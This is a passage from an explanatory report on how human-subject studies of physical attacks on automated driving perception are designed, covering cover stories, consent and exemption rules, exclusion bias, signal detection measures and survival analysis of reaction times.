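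### Can a computer score replace human participants?

Testing people is slow, so security researchers often use a formula to estimate how noticeable an alteration is. The simplest formulas compare the altered picture with the original, pixel by pixel. The L1 score adds up the sizes of all the changes. The L2 score squares each change, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives large changes more weight. If 100 pixels each change by 1, the L1 score is 100 and the L2 score is 10. If a single pixel changes by 100, both scores are 100.

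Two other scores are meant to approximate human vision. Average structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two pictures, and perturbation sensitivity distance accounts for how visible a change is likely to be.

Ma and colleagues calculated the correlation between each score and each of their three measures of awareness. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

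| Image score | Gaze | Take-over | Rated abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −0.11 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| L2 | 0.36 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Average structural similarity | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.54 |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.36 |

None of the scores matched all three measures. For L1, L2 and perturbation sensitivity distance, participants even tended to rate signs with larger changes as less abnormal. The −0.54 for structural similarity makes more sense, because that score normally rises as two pictures become more alike.

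Ma and colleagues see L2 as the most relevant score, but they tested only eight altered signs, which is too few to pick the best one. If each sign counts as one observation, a correlation would need to be about 0.74 or stronger to be unlikely to arise by chance. The data also don't justify using any of the scores as a substitute for people.

The human measures were not always consistent with each other either. One kind of altered sign had a perturbation sensitivity distance of 1.0, while most of the others scored between 0.12 and 0.22. Participants looked at it longer and rated it more abnormal than most, yet it had the lowest of the four published take-over rates, at 52%. The signs with a dark shadow had low scores but the highest take-over rate, at 81%. One participant switched to manual driving after seeing "a big black hole on a stop sign" and guessing that it was broken.

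An image score can't account for that kind of guess. It also compares the altered sign with the original, and drivers never see the two side by side. They see a small, moving sign at a distance and judge whether it looks like it belongs on the road. Image scores are more useful for checking the footage, for example to confirm that an attack clip and its comparison clip differ only where the researchers intended.

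## What participants are told: cover stories, consent and debriefing

Unlike a score computed from an image, a participant's answer depends on what the researchers said beforehand. If they say that some clips contain a mark designed to mislead the car, participants will search the road for it, which a driver supervising the system on an ordinary trip has no reason to do. But if they don't mention the mark, participants consent without knowing the study's purpose. Researchers studying these attacks have usually told participants part of the truth, and their choice of what to reveal may have affected how many people noticed the attack.

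### Four ways to describe a study

| Approach | What researchers might tell participants | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | "Some clips contain markings designed to mislead the car" | Participants search for markings |
| Incomplete disclosure | "We are studying how people supervise automated cars" | Participants don't know they are helping to test an attack |
| False purpose | "We are comparing the graphics of two driving simulators" | Participants agree to a study that doesn't exist |
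| Authorized deception | "We can't explain the full purpose until the end, and some of what we tell you may be misleading" | Participants may become suspicious |

The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed authorized deception in 2004. Participants know that the researchers are hiding something, but not what it is, and can refuse to take part on those terms.

Full disclosure can still be useful because it shows how many people could find the attack if they tried. If people who are looking for bright stripes on the road miss them, drivers who aren't looking will almost certainly miss them too. Ideally, researchers would warn one randomly chosen group and leave another unwarned. If 70% of the warned group and 20% of the unwarned group detected the attack, that would suggest drivers can see it but don't think to look for it, so training might help. If the figures were 25% and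 20%, training would be nearly useless. Researchers would also need to compare how often each group responded to unaltered clips, because warned participants are likely to press the key more often even when there is no attack.

### Weather, road surfaces and a headset

The weather cover story in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* was partly true, since the clips did show two kinds of weather. The researchers wanted to reduce bias in the responses, but the story may have introduced a different bias. The attack consisted of sunlight and shade, so participants who thought the study was about weather might have attributed a bright stripe on the road to the weather and been less likely to press the key. The researchers could have checked this by giving half of the participants a cover story unrelated to light, such as that the study was about how smoothly the car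 drives.

The cover story in the road-patch survey may have had the opposite effect. Sato, Shen and colleagues explain in *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper, that they did not mention security because this kind of attack was new. They told participants only that the survey was about drivers' decisions for different road surface patterns, "such as road patches and scratches". That wording named the part of the scene that contained the attack, so it probably made people pay more attention to the patches than a driver would, though it may also have made patches sound like an ordinary part of driving. Either way, it should have affected answers about the dirty patch and the plain one about equally.

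Ma and colleagues advertised their virtual-reality study as a test of how usable the headset was for operating an automated car, to avoid influencing how participants behaved. Their cover story is the most neutral of the three about where to look, because it mentions neither signs nor the road. However, a person testing new software may assume that a car driving past a stop sign is a bug and not react. Participants also practiced braking, steering and taking over control during a warm-up of about 10 minutes, which may have led them to expect that they would soon need to take over.

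It is unclear how long this cover story lasted, because Ma and colleagues also report that they "comprehensively informed" each participant about the study's purpose. The consent form, which participants read at the start of the session, may have explained more than the advertisement did. If so, some of the 42% who took over at the altered sign on the first drive may have been expecting an altered sign. Alternatively, both the advertisement and the form may have given usability as the purpose. Publishing the exact wording of the advertisement, consent form and instructions would have resolved this, and takes only a page.

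### Hints that a cover story can't hide

In 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne argued that participants try to work out what an experimenter expects and then behave accordingly. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics. In one of his tests, people spent hours doing pages of sums and tearing up each page when they finished it, simply because an experimenter had asked them to.

An instruction to press a key when something seems abnormal is a strong cue to look for abnormal events, whatever the cover story. Participants in the shadow study may have believed the videos were about weather but would still have wondered why they needed a key for abnormal events. Some may have pressed it in the comparison clips because they thought they were supposed to find something.

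Researchers can weaken the cue by giving participants ordinary reasons to respond. If a clip contains a braking truck, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the curb, participants have obvious reasons to press the key, and the misleading patch is one more thing that might deserve a response. They will still be more alert than many real drivers, but they will have less reason to search the road surface.

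Some evidence exists on how much a warning changes what people notice, although none of it comes from the ideal experiment with two random groups. Ma and colleagues taught participants about the attacks before the second drive, using examples that differed from the signs on that drive. More participants then took over at the altered sign, and more noticed the car's mistake. After the first drive, 57 people correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally at the third intersection, 24 chose the wrong intersection, and 10 reported nothing abnormal. After the second drive, 75 answered correctly. Practice could explain much of both improvements.

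General warnings seem to have less effect. Asking people to watch for rare hazards made no significant difference in the dashcam experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues, and some of the Volvo test-track drivers crashed despite reminders to supervise the car. Telling people to stay alert may have little effect compared with showing them what an attack looks like. The studies differ too much to establish this, but it would be cheap to test, and carmakers could use the answer when writing instructions for drivers.

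### When US rules allow researchers to hide the purpose

The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, govern studies supported by federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The shadow study and the road-patch survey both received money from one such agency, the National Science Foundation. A carmaker that paid for its own study might not have to follow these rules.

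An institutional review board (IRB) checks whether a study meets the rules. It has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are outside science, and someone with no other connection to the institution.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must normally explain a study's purpose, how long it will take, what participants will do and any reasonably foreseeable risks. They must also tell people that taking part is voluntary and they can stop at any time without penalty. A review board may let researchers leave out or change some of this information only if it finds and documents that five conditions are met.

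| What the board must find | How it might apply to a test with driving clips |
|---|---|
| The study involves no more than minimal risk | Watching a simulated drive is rarely riskier than everyday life, though a headset can make people dizzy |
| The researchers could not practicably do the study without the change | Participants would search for the attack if they knew about it |
| If the data identify people, the study could not practicably use data that don't | Researchers can usually store key presses under a random number |
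| The change will not harm participants' rights or welfare | Participants can still stop, and the researchers hide no risk from them |
| Participants will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate | The researchers explain the attack in a debriefing |

The second finding deserves more scrutiny than the others. A board might accept that naming the attack would ruin the study, but that doesn't justify inventing a false purpose when an incomplete description would work just as well. "We are studying how people supervise automated cars" would have been true of all three studies, and it would have given participants less of a hint than a story about road surfaces.

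Even when a board lets researchers change what they tell participants, it can't remove the duty to provide the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. (A board can also waive consent entirely, on the same five findings, but that would be hard to justify when participants are sitting in front of a screen and the researchers can easily ask them.)

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues showed some participants a simulated car hitting a truck. Someone who had recently been in a serious crash might well refuse to watch that. The researchers could tell everyone that the clips may include a simulated collision, without saying what causes it. The warning would make participants slightly more watchful, but by the same amount in every group. Ma and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving other cars and pedestrians out of their virtual roads, partly because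 of ethical concerns about hypothetical accidents.

A harder case is a person who would object to the research itself. Surveys like these show which version of an attack people are least likely to notice, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Some people might not want to contribute to that, and a board could reasonably decide that they should be told beforehand. Authorized deception doesn't fully solve this problem, because a person who agrees to a hidden purpose may assume it is harmless.

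### What "approved" and "exempt" mean

Some studies are exempt from these consent requirements. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lists the conditions. One exemption covers surveys and interviews, and another covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and painless tasks for adults, such as playing an online game.

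If researchers mislead people about the nature or purpose of a study, the exemption for benign tasks applies only if the participants agreed in advance to take part, knowing that the researchers would mislead them or keep them unaware. This is effectively authorized deception, although the exemption doesn't use that term.

HHS (2017) published an advisory committee's recommendations on how to apply this exemption, and two of the examples are relevant to a driving study. In one, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal without knowing that it is about tipping policies. The committee considers this exempt because the customers know that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. In the other, which the committee also considers exempt, a camera records people's eye movements as they look at photographs of faces. A 20-minute test with driving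 clips, key presses and a gaze camera would therefore probably qualify, as long as participants agreed beforehand that the researchers could hide its purpose.

Adding a heart-rate sensor would probably disqualify the test, because the committee rejects data from devices attached to the body. It is less clear whether a headset with a built-in eye tracker would also disqualify it, because the camera in the committee's example was not attached to the person. The committee also rejects a simulated dating app in which every student is turned down, even though the students know that the researchers are withholding something, because many would feel humiliated, both at the time and when they learned the truth. A driving study in which researchers blamed participants for a simulated death could be rejected for a similar reason.

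The committee isn't entirely consistent about what counts as deception. It treats not mentioning the tipping policies as deception, but it doesn't discuss whether students are deceived in another example, where they try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution.

Sato and colleagues' survey was exempt because, they report, it collected no identifying information and didn't target any sensitive population. These reasons fit the exemption for surveys, which has no separate condition about deception. If the board had treated the pictures of patches as an intervention, the deception condition would probably have applied, because the committee's tipping example suggests that leaving out the real subject is enough to trigger it. The paper doesn't name the exemption or describe an advance agreement to a hidden purpose. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "exempt" how the board viewed the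 cover story, though this doesn't show that anyone broke the rules.

"Approved" is not much more informative. It means that a board reviewed the study and allowed it within certain limits. The shadow study's researchers write that board approval ensured informed consent, but they don't explain what the board allowed them to withhold. An exempt study isn't necessarily more careless than an approved one, because exemption often just means that a study is short, harmless and anonymous.

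Neither label is evidence that the results are right. A board may consider a study's design when it weighs the risks, but its job is to protect participants. A board could properly approve a test in which the car drives at different speeds in the attack and comparison clips, because that flaw doesn't harm participants.

The Common Rule's consent and exemption sections were both still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), but HHS is considering a revision that would simplify the rule and expand some exemptions. If more clip tests become exempt, readers will depend even more on researchers to describe what they told participants.

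Professional codes can be stricter. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, in the version that took effect in 2017, allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Under standard 8.08, psychologists should also promptly give participants a chance to learn about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and correct any misconceptions they know about.

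The code applies to psychologists, so most computer-security researchers don't have to follow it. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement covers all academic fields at institutions funded by the country's federal research agencies. It also links altered consent to minimal risk and debriefing, and lets participants have their data removed where possible. The US consent section requires only that participants receive more information afterwards, when appropriate, and doesn't mention withdrawing data.

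### Is the deception worth it?

The main objection to cover stories is that people have a right to decide what they contribute to, even if taking part does them no harm. Someone who agrees to help with a study of weather hasn't agreed to help test an attack. Defenders of cover stories reply that the burden on participants is tiny, that an attack drivers can't see could kill people, and that a study can't measure how unwarned drivers perform if it warns them first. This argument is fairly convincing for a 10-minute clip test, but much less so for a study on a real road, where a surprised driver could be hurt.

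Another objection to deception is that people who learn they were misled in one study may distrust later ones, even honest ones. Experimental economists often avoid deception for this reason. The risk is probably greatest on sites like Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where the same people take part in many studies. A participant who has learned that "road surface patterns" meant "attacks" will be harder to surprise next time. Researchers can reduce the harm by withholding information instead of giving false information, and by explaining why they did so. At the end of a study, they could also ask participants how often researchers have misled them in the past, and check whether those who answer "often" press the key more.

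Authorized deception answers much of the first objection, but it might affect the results. People who know that researchers may mislead them could become suspicious of everything, including the unaltered clips. Researchers could test this by including the extra sentence in the consent form for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the two groups responded to about the same share of comparison clips, and to about the same share of attack clips, the sentence would have had very little effect, and later studies could include it with more confidence.

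### When noticing the attack gets someone excluded

Researchers who use a cover story often run a suspicion check, in which they ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about and exclude those who guessed. Excluding someone who heard about the study from a friend makes sense, because that person had effectively been warned. But the check can also exclude people who guessed because they noticed the attack, as may have happened in the shadow study.

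Suppose 60 people watch a clip of an attack. Twelve notice it and 48 miss it, so the missed-detection rate is 80%. Five of the 12 then tell the researchers that the study must be about false lane lines, and the researchers exclude them.

| Who the researchers count | People | Noticed | Missed | Missed-detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80% |
| Everyone except five who noticed and guessed | 55 | 7 | 48 | 87% |
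| Everyone except five who missed the attack but guessed | 55 | 12 | 43 | 78% |

The attack now seems harder to notice, although nobody's behavior has changed. If the five people who guessed had all missed the attack, perhaps because they had read about similar research, excluding them would have lowered the rate slightly. So the direction of the bias depends on who guesses, but people who have just seen something odd on the road are more likely to guess that the study is about it.

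The same arithmetic can be run backwards from a reported rate. Suppose a paper excludes five of its 60 participants and reports that 80% of the remaining 55, or 44 people, missed the attack. If all five excluded participants had noticed it, the missed-detection rate for the full group would be 44 out of 60, or 73%.

The shadow study doesn't make clear which participants its check excluded. The researchers say they asked questions to find out whether participants "had inferred the true purpose" of the study, and excluded people who indicated "prior awareness" of its objective. Excluding only people who knew the purpose before the first clip would be easy to defend. But if the researchers also excluded people who worked it out from the videos, the published rates of 80% and 85% are probably too high. Without the number of exclusions, readers can't tell how large the error might be.

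Suspicion checks can also miss participants who guessed the study's purpose. Participants may realize that admitting they guessed would spoil their data, and researchers have little reason to press them because they would lose a participant. Orne called this a pact of ignorance. Paid participants may also worry about losing their payment. Researchers should therefore tell participants that their answers won't affect payment, and start with an open question such as "What do you think this study was about?" They can then ask what gave participants that idea and when it occurred to them. A participant may guess correctly because a friend told them or because they saw strange stripes in the second clip, but only the first is a good reason to exclude them.

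A separate group that watches only unaltered clips would show how often people guess the study's purpose without seeing an attack. If one person in 30 guesses it in that group, and six in 30 guess it after seeing an attack, most of the correct guesses in the second group probably come from noticing the attack. Whoever classifies the answers shouldn't know which clips the participant saw or when they pressed the key, since a vague answer such as "something about the road" could be classified as correct or incorrect.

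The simplest remedy is to publish the results with and without the exclusions. In the example, the researchers would report that 48 of 60 people missed the attack, and that 48 of the 55 who didn't guess the purpose missed it. They should also decide on the exclusion rule before they collect data, and apply it to the comparison clips too. Someone who suspects a trick may also press the key during those clips, so excluding these people can lower the number of false alarms as well as detections.

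### A good debriefing

Debriefing should start after the suspicion check. The researchers can then explain what they were really studying and why they didn't say so earlier. Showing the attack clip next to the unaltered clip would help, since many participants won't know what they missed. The researchers don't need to explain how to make the attack.

Researchers should also tell participants that most people miss the attack, if that is true. Someone who learns that they let a car drive toward a wall may feel foolish or decide that they are a bad driver. People who spotted the attack need context too, because noticing it in a quiet room doesn't mean they would notice it on a highway after an hour of driving.

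For many participants, the most useful part of a debriefing is what they learn about their own cars. Most people in the road-patch survey had used automated lane centering, and most would have let the car continue toward the patch. The published description of the survey doesn't mention a debriefing. If there wasn't one, these drivers missed a chance to learn that a patch that looks harmless to them can mislead a car, and that the car may not warn them. Ma and colleagues did give their participants this information, but as part of the experiment, when they explained the attacks before the second drive.

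Participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know the study's real purpose, because only then can they make a fully informed decision about it. If they were recruited anonymously, as in the shadow study, researchers need to plan how to identify each person's key presses. A simple solution is to show each participant a random code at the end, which they can send to the researchers within two weeks to have their data deleted. Participants should be paid whether or not they withdraw their data.

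Withdrawals can affect the results in the same way as exclusions. If six of the 48 people who missed the attack in the example withdrew out of embarrassment, the missed-detection rate would fall from 80% to 78%. The researchers can't use the withdrawn data to correct this, but they can report how many people withdrew.

When participants know each other, as students at the same university often do, one person who has just been debriefed could tell the next 10 about the false lane lines before their sessions. Researchers can ask participants to keep the purpose secret until a certain date, but some will talk anyway. Researchers could instead send everyone the full explanation on the day the last session ends, as long as nobody leaves upset and the wait is short. A study that lasts several months shouldn't do this, because some participants would supervise their own cars for months without information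 that might help them.

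## Calculating missed detections and false alarms

After deciding which participants to exclude, researchers have a record of who pressed the key during each clip. Attack studies usually reduce this record to a missed-detection rate, which alone can't distinguish failure to see the attack from reluctance to press the key.

### Ability to tell and readiness to press

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they respond. Under this theory, each clip in a test makes a viewer more or less suspicious, and the viewer presses the key when that suspicion passes a personal threshold. Suspicion varies even between viewings of the same clip because attention wanders. If viewers can tell that something is wrong, the attack clips will make them more suspicious on average than the comparison clips.

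Sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between those two averages, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula for working out d' from people's responses:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is one minus the missed-detection rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means people cannot tell an attack from ordinary driving.

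A second number, c, measures readiness to respond:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A positive c means people are reluctant to press the key, and a negative c means they are eager to. Three invented participants show how much this tendency can matter.

| Participant | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Missed-detection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant | 16% | 2.3% | 84% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
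| Slightly reluctant | 50% | 16% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Eager | 84% | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

All three can tell the clips apart equally well, but a study would report that 84% of attacks went unnoticed if its participants were like the first person, and 16% if they were like the third.

Such shifts also happen in real experiments. In the main dashcam experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people missed more than twice as large a share of the hazards when hazards were rare as when they were common. They did not become any worse at recognizing hazards, since the average hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 2.3 when hazards were common and 2.5 when they were rare, but c rose from about 0.2 to 1.0.

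The right remedy for misses depends on their cause. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because the inspectors become more reluctant to respond, and remedies for reluctance would fail if their sensitivity had declined instead. Similarly, telling drivers to take over whenever they have doubts could help if they are reluctant to respond, but would mostly lead to needless take-overs if they can't see the attack.

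The formula for d' gives no finite value when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. If participants respond to 12 of 60 attack clips and to none of the comparison clips, the corrected d' is 1.58 with 60 comparison clips but 1.16 with 20, so the result depends partly on the number of comparison clips. This problem would affect any d' calculated from the road-patch survey, because its entry rule guaranteed a false-alarm rate of zero on the unaltered road.

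The formula also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of clip. Researchers can't check this from key presses alone. They can test whether the spreads are equal by asking participants to rate how sure they are that something was wrong, because they can then calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds instead of one.

### The shadow study's clear-weather figures

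In clear weather, participants in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* responded to 20% of the attack clips and 14% of the comparison clips. This gives:

d' = z(0.20) − z(0.14) = −0.84 − (−1.08) = 0.24

c = −(−0.84 − 1.08) / 2 = 0.96

A d' of 0.24 is very low. If people with that sensitivity watched both clips and had to pick the one with the attack, the theory predicts they would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

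The value of c shows that participants were also reluctant to press the key. With the same sensitivity and a c of 0, they would have responded to about 55% of the attack clips and 45% of the comparison clips, so the missed-detection rate would have been about 45% instead of 80%.

The same calculation isn't possible for the wet road because the false-alarm rate for the wet comparison clip is unpublished. A false-alarm rate of 15% would give a d' of 0, and a rate of 5% would give 0.61, more than twice the clear-weather value.

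Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives a simpler measure, which is 6 percentage points for clear weather. But the same gap can reflect very different levels of sensitivity. A rise from 47% to 53% corresponds to a d' of 0.15, while a rise from 0.5% to 6.5% corresponds to a d' of 1.06. The gap is still useful because it estimates how many more people in 100 respond when the attack is present.

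The d' of 0.24 describes the group, and individual participants may have been more sensitive. Suppose half of a group behaves like the very reluctant participant in the table and half like the eager one. Together they respond to 50% of the attack clips and 26% of the comparison clips, which gives a d' of 0.64, although each participant has a d' of 1. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise researchers to combine people's data only if they have similar sensitivity and readiness to respond. There is no way to check whether these participants were similar, because each saw only one attack clip and one comparison clip in each kind of weather.

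### Counting presses over the same length of time

In the shadow study, the researchers counted a miss when a participant did not press the key while the strips were on the road. They don't say which part of the comparison clip the 86% no-alert rate covers. If it covers the whole clip, it isn't comparable to the miss rate.

Counting false alarms over the whole comparison clip, instead of over a period as long as the attack, could greatly change the result. Suppose the comparison clip lasts 60 seconds, the strips are on the road for 10 seconds of the attack clip, and 14% of participants press the key at some point in the comparison clip. If those presses are spread evenly over the minute, only about 2.5% of participants press in any particular 10 seconds.

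| Part of the comparison clip counted | False-alarm rate | Hit rate in 10 seconds | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 14% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 30 seconds | 7.3% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 10 seconds | 2.5% | 20% | 1.12 |

With a d' of 1.12, people would pick out the attack clip about 79% of the time, compared with 57% for a d' of 0.24. Every row counts the same behavior differently, so the d' of 0.24 is right only if the researchers counted presses over equal periods. If they didn't, participants may have noticed the strips much more often than the published figures suggest.

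Researchers in other fields have dealt with this problem. In *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments*, a study of hearing, they counted hits and false alarms over windows of the same length, two seconds. In *Attentional modulation as a mechanism for enhanced facial emotion discrimination*, they used a formula by Bendixen and Andersen for tests that run continuously:

false-alarm rate = F / (TS/TR − NT)

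F is the number of false alarms, TS is the total time, TR is the length of the response window and NT is the number of targets, which in a driving study would be attacks. A 10-minute drive contains 120 five-second windows, so if two contain an attack, 118 are left. A participant who presses the key six times outside the attack windows has a false-alarm rate of 6/118, or about 5%.

If the windows are equal in length, the exact length may matter less. *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions* recalculated d' with response windows of 1.35 to 4.35 seconds. Window length had a statistically significant effect but explained only about 1% of the variation in d'. It could matter more in a driving clip, because a patch on the road comes into view gradually, while an alert sound begins at a definite moment. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation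 with a few different lengths.

### How precise the percentages are

Even with equal windows, a group of 60 can't give a very precise rate. If 12 of 60 people responded to the clear attack clip in the shadow study, the missed-detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. (If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.)

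This interval comes from the Wilson method, which works better for small groups than the simplest textbook method. If all 20 people in a study missed an attack, the textbook method would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 20 people could settle the matter. The Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%. Its formula is:

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

Here, p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

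For the wet attack clip, 51 misses out of 60 would give an interval of about 74% to 92%. This interval overlaps so much with the clear-weather one that we can't tell from the study whether the weather made a difference.

The difference between 20% and 14% is even less certain. If two separate groups of 60 people had watched the clear clips, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +19 percentage points, so the strips might have made people slightly less likely to press the key or prompted almost a fifth of them to press it. The interval for d' would run from about −0.3 to 0.8.

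One of the two doubtful assumptions behind these calculations is that 60 people watched each clip. The number left after exclusions is unknown, and the 86% figure isn't possible with 60 people and normal rounding, since 51 out of 60 is 85% and 52 out of 60 is 87%.

If the same people watched all three clips and the researchers rounded normally, 59 is the only group size up to 60 that gives 80%, 85% and 86%. That would mean they excluded only one person. A group of 60 would also fit if they dropped the decimals, turning 86.7% into 86%. Using 59 instead of 60 moves the ends of the interval for the clear attack clip by less than one percentage point.

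The other assumption is that different people watched the attack and comparison clips. The same people probably watched both, which calls for a different test.

### Several clips per person

When each person watches both clips, McNemar's test uses only the people who responded to one clip but not the other, because those who responded to both or to neither give no information about the difference between the clips. The shadow study used this test to compare lane-detection software but reports no statistical test for its human participants.

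Suppose that 12 participants responded to the clear attack clip and eight to the clear comparison clip. The number who responded to only one clip depends on how many responded to both, which the researchers don't report. If all eight also responded to the attack clip, four people responded only to the attack and nobody responded only to the comparison. If nobody responded to both, 12 people responded only to the attack and eight only to the comparison.

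In the first case, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is the chance of a split at least that uneven if the strips had no effect. In the second case, the p-value is about 0.50. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. A less cautious version of the test, called mid-p, gives 0.06 in the first case, just above the cutoff. These p-values are valid only if the researchers counted presses over equal periods.

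Researchers often show each person many clips to get more data, but 10 answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of 10 people. Someone who is reluctant to press the key will be reluctant every time. Suppose 60 people each watch 10 attack clips and miss 80% of them. If the 600 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 600 trials contain only as much information as 162 independent ones:

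600 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 162

The margin of error is then about 6 points, twice as large.

With enough clips, researchers can calculate d' for each person and then analyze those values. They can also use a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates the effect of the attack while accounting for differences between people and between clips, such as a participant who presses often or a road that makes everyone nervous. If the model uses the same bell curve as signal detection theory (a probit model), the estimated effect of the attack is a d'.

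A mixed model can't make up for testing only one or two roads, however many people take part.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The shadow study treated the similarity between the 80% and the 86% as a sign that participants couldn't tell the attack from normal driving. But small studies often fail to detect real differences.

Suppose the strips really do raise the response rate from 14% to 20%. A study with two separate groups of 60 would have only about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, each group would need about 610 people:

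(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.06² ≈ 610

The study would need about 1,220 people in total. It could be much smaller if each person watched both clips, depending on how consistently people respond. If 10% of people would respond to both clips, about 300 participants would be enough.

Psychologists make the same mistake. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a finding that around 38% of articles with nonsignificant results in one psychology journal concluded that there was no effect.

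*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. But researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the difference is too small to matter. They first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, such as 10 percentage points in either direction. They then test whether the true difference is above −10 points and whether it is below +10 points. If both tests are significant, they can treat the difference as negligible. An easy way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

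If we treat the clear-weather clips as if separate groups of 60 had watched them, the 90% interval for the difference is about −5 to +17 points. Because the interval includes zero and also extends beyond +10, the study hasn't shown either that the strips made a difference or that the difference is negligible. Lakens calls this kind of result undetermined.

A very large study could produce the opposite combination. If 5,000 people watched each clip and the response rates were 17% and 15%, the difference would be statistically significant, but its 90% interval would run from about 1 to 3 points. People could tell the clips apart, but so rarely that the attack would still count as well hidden under the 10-point limit.

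Choosing the limit is the hardest part. In research on back pain, one accepted minimum is a change of 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale, because that is roughly when patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same. Perception attacks have no comparable figure. Researchers who claim that an attack is well hidden could decide beforehand that fewer than 10 extra responses per 100 people are negligible. Others might prefer five, but they could still see what the claim means. This claim needs only an upper limit, because an attack that made people less likely to respond would be even better hidden.

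Lowering the allowed difference between response rates requires many more people. If the true response rate is 17% for both clips, a study that shows each clip to a separate group needs about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by no more than 10 percentage points. For a limit of five points, it needs about 970 per group.

### Reaction times for people who never react

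Misses also distort reaction times. Suppose 10 people watch attack A and 10 others watch attack B, with a six-second response window for both. For attack A, eight people press the key, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 seconds. For attack B, only three press it, after 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

More people missed attack B (70%) than attack A (20%), but the average recorded reaction time makes B look easier to notice, at 2 seconds compared with 3 seconds for A. The average is misleading because it leaves out everyone who never pressed the key. For those people, researchers know only that any reaction would have taken more than six seconds. Statisticians call such a reaction time censored.

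Replacing the missing reaction times with the average of the others doesn't help. For attack B, it would credit seven people who pressed nothing with a reaction time of 2 seconds. *Survival analysis* (2014), a paper about tests in which drivers watch traffic clips and press a button when they see a hazard, criticizes this practice. Using simulations and real data, it found that common ways of handling missing responses gave values that were too low and that survival analysis was accurate.

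Survival analysis comes from medical research, where researchers use it to track how many patients are still alive after a given time. In a clip test, the same method can be used to track how many people have not yet responded.

| Time since the window opened | No response yet, attack A | No response yet, attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 1 second | 90% | 90% |
| 2 seconds | 70% | 80% |
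| 3 seconds | 50% | 70% |
| 4 seconds | 30% | 70% |
| 5 seconds | 20% | 70% |
| 6 seconds | 20% | 70% |

The last row contains the missed-detection rates. The other rows show what the rates would have been with a shorter window, which is useful because drivers have less time to respond in a faster car. If participants had to respond within three seconds, 50% would have missed attack A and 70% would have missed attack B. The median reaction time for attack A is therefore three seconds. Attack B has no measurable median because fewer than half of the participants responded.

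The curve for attack B is flat from three seconds onward, which suggests that some people would not have noticed the attack however long they watched. If so, an average reaction time for everyone would be meaningless, but researchers can still report how many people had responded by each moment.

Researchers can also calculate the chance that someone who has not yet responded will do so in the next second. Statisticians call this the hazard, a term unrelated to road hazards. Five people had not responded to attack A after three seconds, and two of them responded during the next second, so the hazard was 40%. Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, recommend this measure because it shows when responses become more likely. The abstract of *Event-History Analysis for Psychological Time-to-Event Data*, a tutorial on the same methods,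 similarly says that comparing averages can conceal when an effect begins.

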